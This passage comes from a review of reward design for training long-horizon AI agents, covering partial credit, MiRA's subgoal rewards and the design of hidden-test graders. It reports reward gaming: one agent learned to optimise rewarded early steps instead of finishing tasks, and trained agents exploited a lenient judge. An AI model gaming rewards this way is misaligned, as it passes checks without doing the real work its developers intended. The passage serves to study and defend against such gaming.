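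After both stages of training, the model completed 11 of 40 unseen office tasks (27.5%), up from 4 (10.0%). It also improved by 2.8 to 9.6 points on five outside benchmarks. Two of these were sets of software tasks, though its training had included none. The results show that training with partial credit can work on long tasks. However, the experiment did not compare partial credit with an outcome reward, or separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit.

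A reward for partial attempts also failed for Mehta and colleagues. When they rewarded the opening portions of a trajectory separately, the agent learned to do well on those portions instead of completing the task, so they switched to a single reward for the whole attempt.

### Subgoals for web agents

The web-agent study provides more direct evidence for subgoal rewards. Its method, MiRA, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each task into subgoals, usually four, and to check during each attempt which ones the agent has completed. A second critic, trained only on successful attempts, estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the agent receives α times the change in this estimate, in addition to the outcome reward.

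This resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the discount factor and combines the extra reward with a critic that predicts only final success. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that the guarantee does not apply. They chose the weight α by experiment:

| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

A moderate weight on subgoal rewards helped, but larger weights made the agent worse than it was without them. The paper describes the tasks used for this comparison as a held-out validation set, but all five rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the main test. The researchers may therefore have tuned the weight on the tasks they later used for evaluation.

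In the main experiment, MiRA raised the success rate of a 12-billion-parameter model on the 165 tasks from 30.9% after a warm start to 43.0%. WebRL reached 35.1% with the same starting model and training budget. Without the progress critic, MiRA levelled off at about the same success rate as WebRL, which suggests that the subgoal rewards caused most of the gain. On all 812 tasks in the wider benchmark, MiRA scored 30.4% and WebRL 24.0%. MiRA's advantage was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 41.2% with MiRA and 38.8% with WebRL.

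Completing the subgoals was a good but imperfect sign of success. The agent succeeded in 79% of the attempts where it completed all of them, but the checker found all of them completed in only 60% of successful attempts. In some of the other successes, the agent took a different valid route, and in others the checker missed a completed subgoal. Rewarding fixed subgoals can therefore discourage an approach that works.

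Training also changed how the agent failed. It got stuck partway through in about 33% of cases before reinforcement learning and 21% afterwards, but the share in which it stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw this rise in all their trained agents and attribute it partly to the judge, which often accepted an attempt because it ended on the right page, without checking the answer.

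### Where partial credit is most useful

Partial credit helps most when groups are small and the model rarely succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure. If half of the attempts meet one of the task's requirements, partial credit for that requirement gives unequal rewards in more than 99% of groups. Partial credit helps less when groups are larger or the model already succeeds fairly often, which fits the small effects in AppWorld and TravelPlanner.

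The extra gradient helps only if the graded parts lead to the whole result. In the example of the undocumented software setting, partial credit could make the agent better at the ordinary steps, but the agent would still have to guess the setting. A grader that could also detect the setting's effect could reward the agent for choosing it even when another step fails. But the agent would first have to try the right setting, just as MiRA gives no useful signal until the agent reaches its first subgoal.

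Partial credit also has to be hard to earn without real progress. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues gave little weight to simple public checks, such as whether a file has the right format. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests with harder inputs, including missing values, renamed fields and rotated images. An agent that processed most of the inputs correctly would therefore earn much more than one that wrote a plausible but empty file. The developer needs to know the task to write such a grader, but can reuse it for every attempt.
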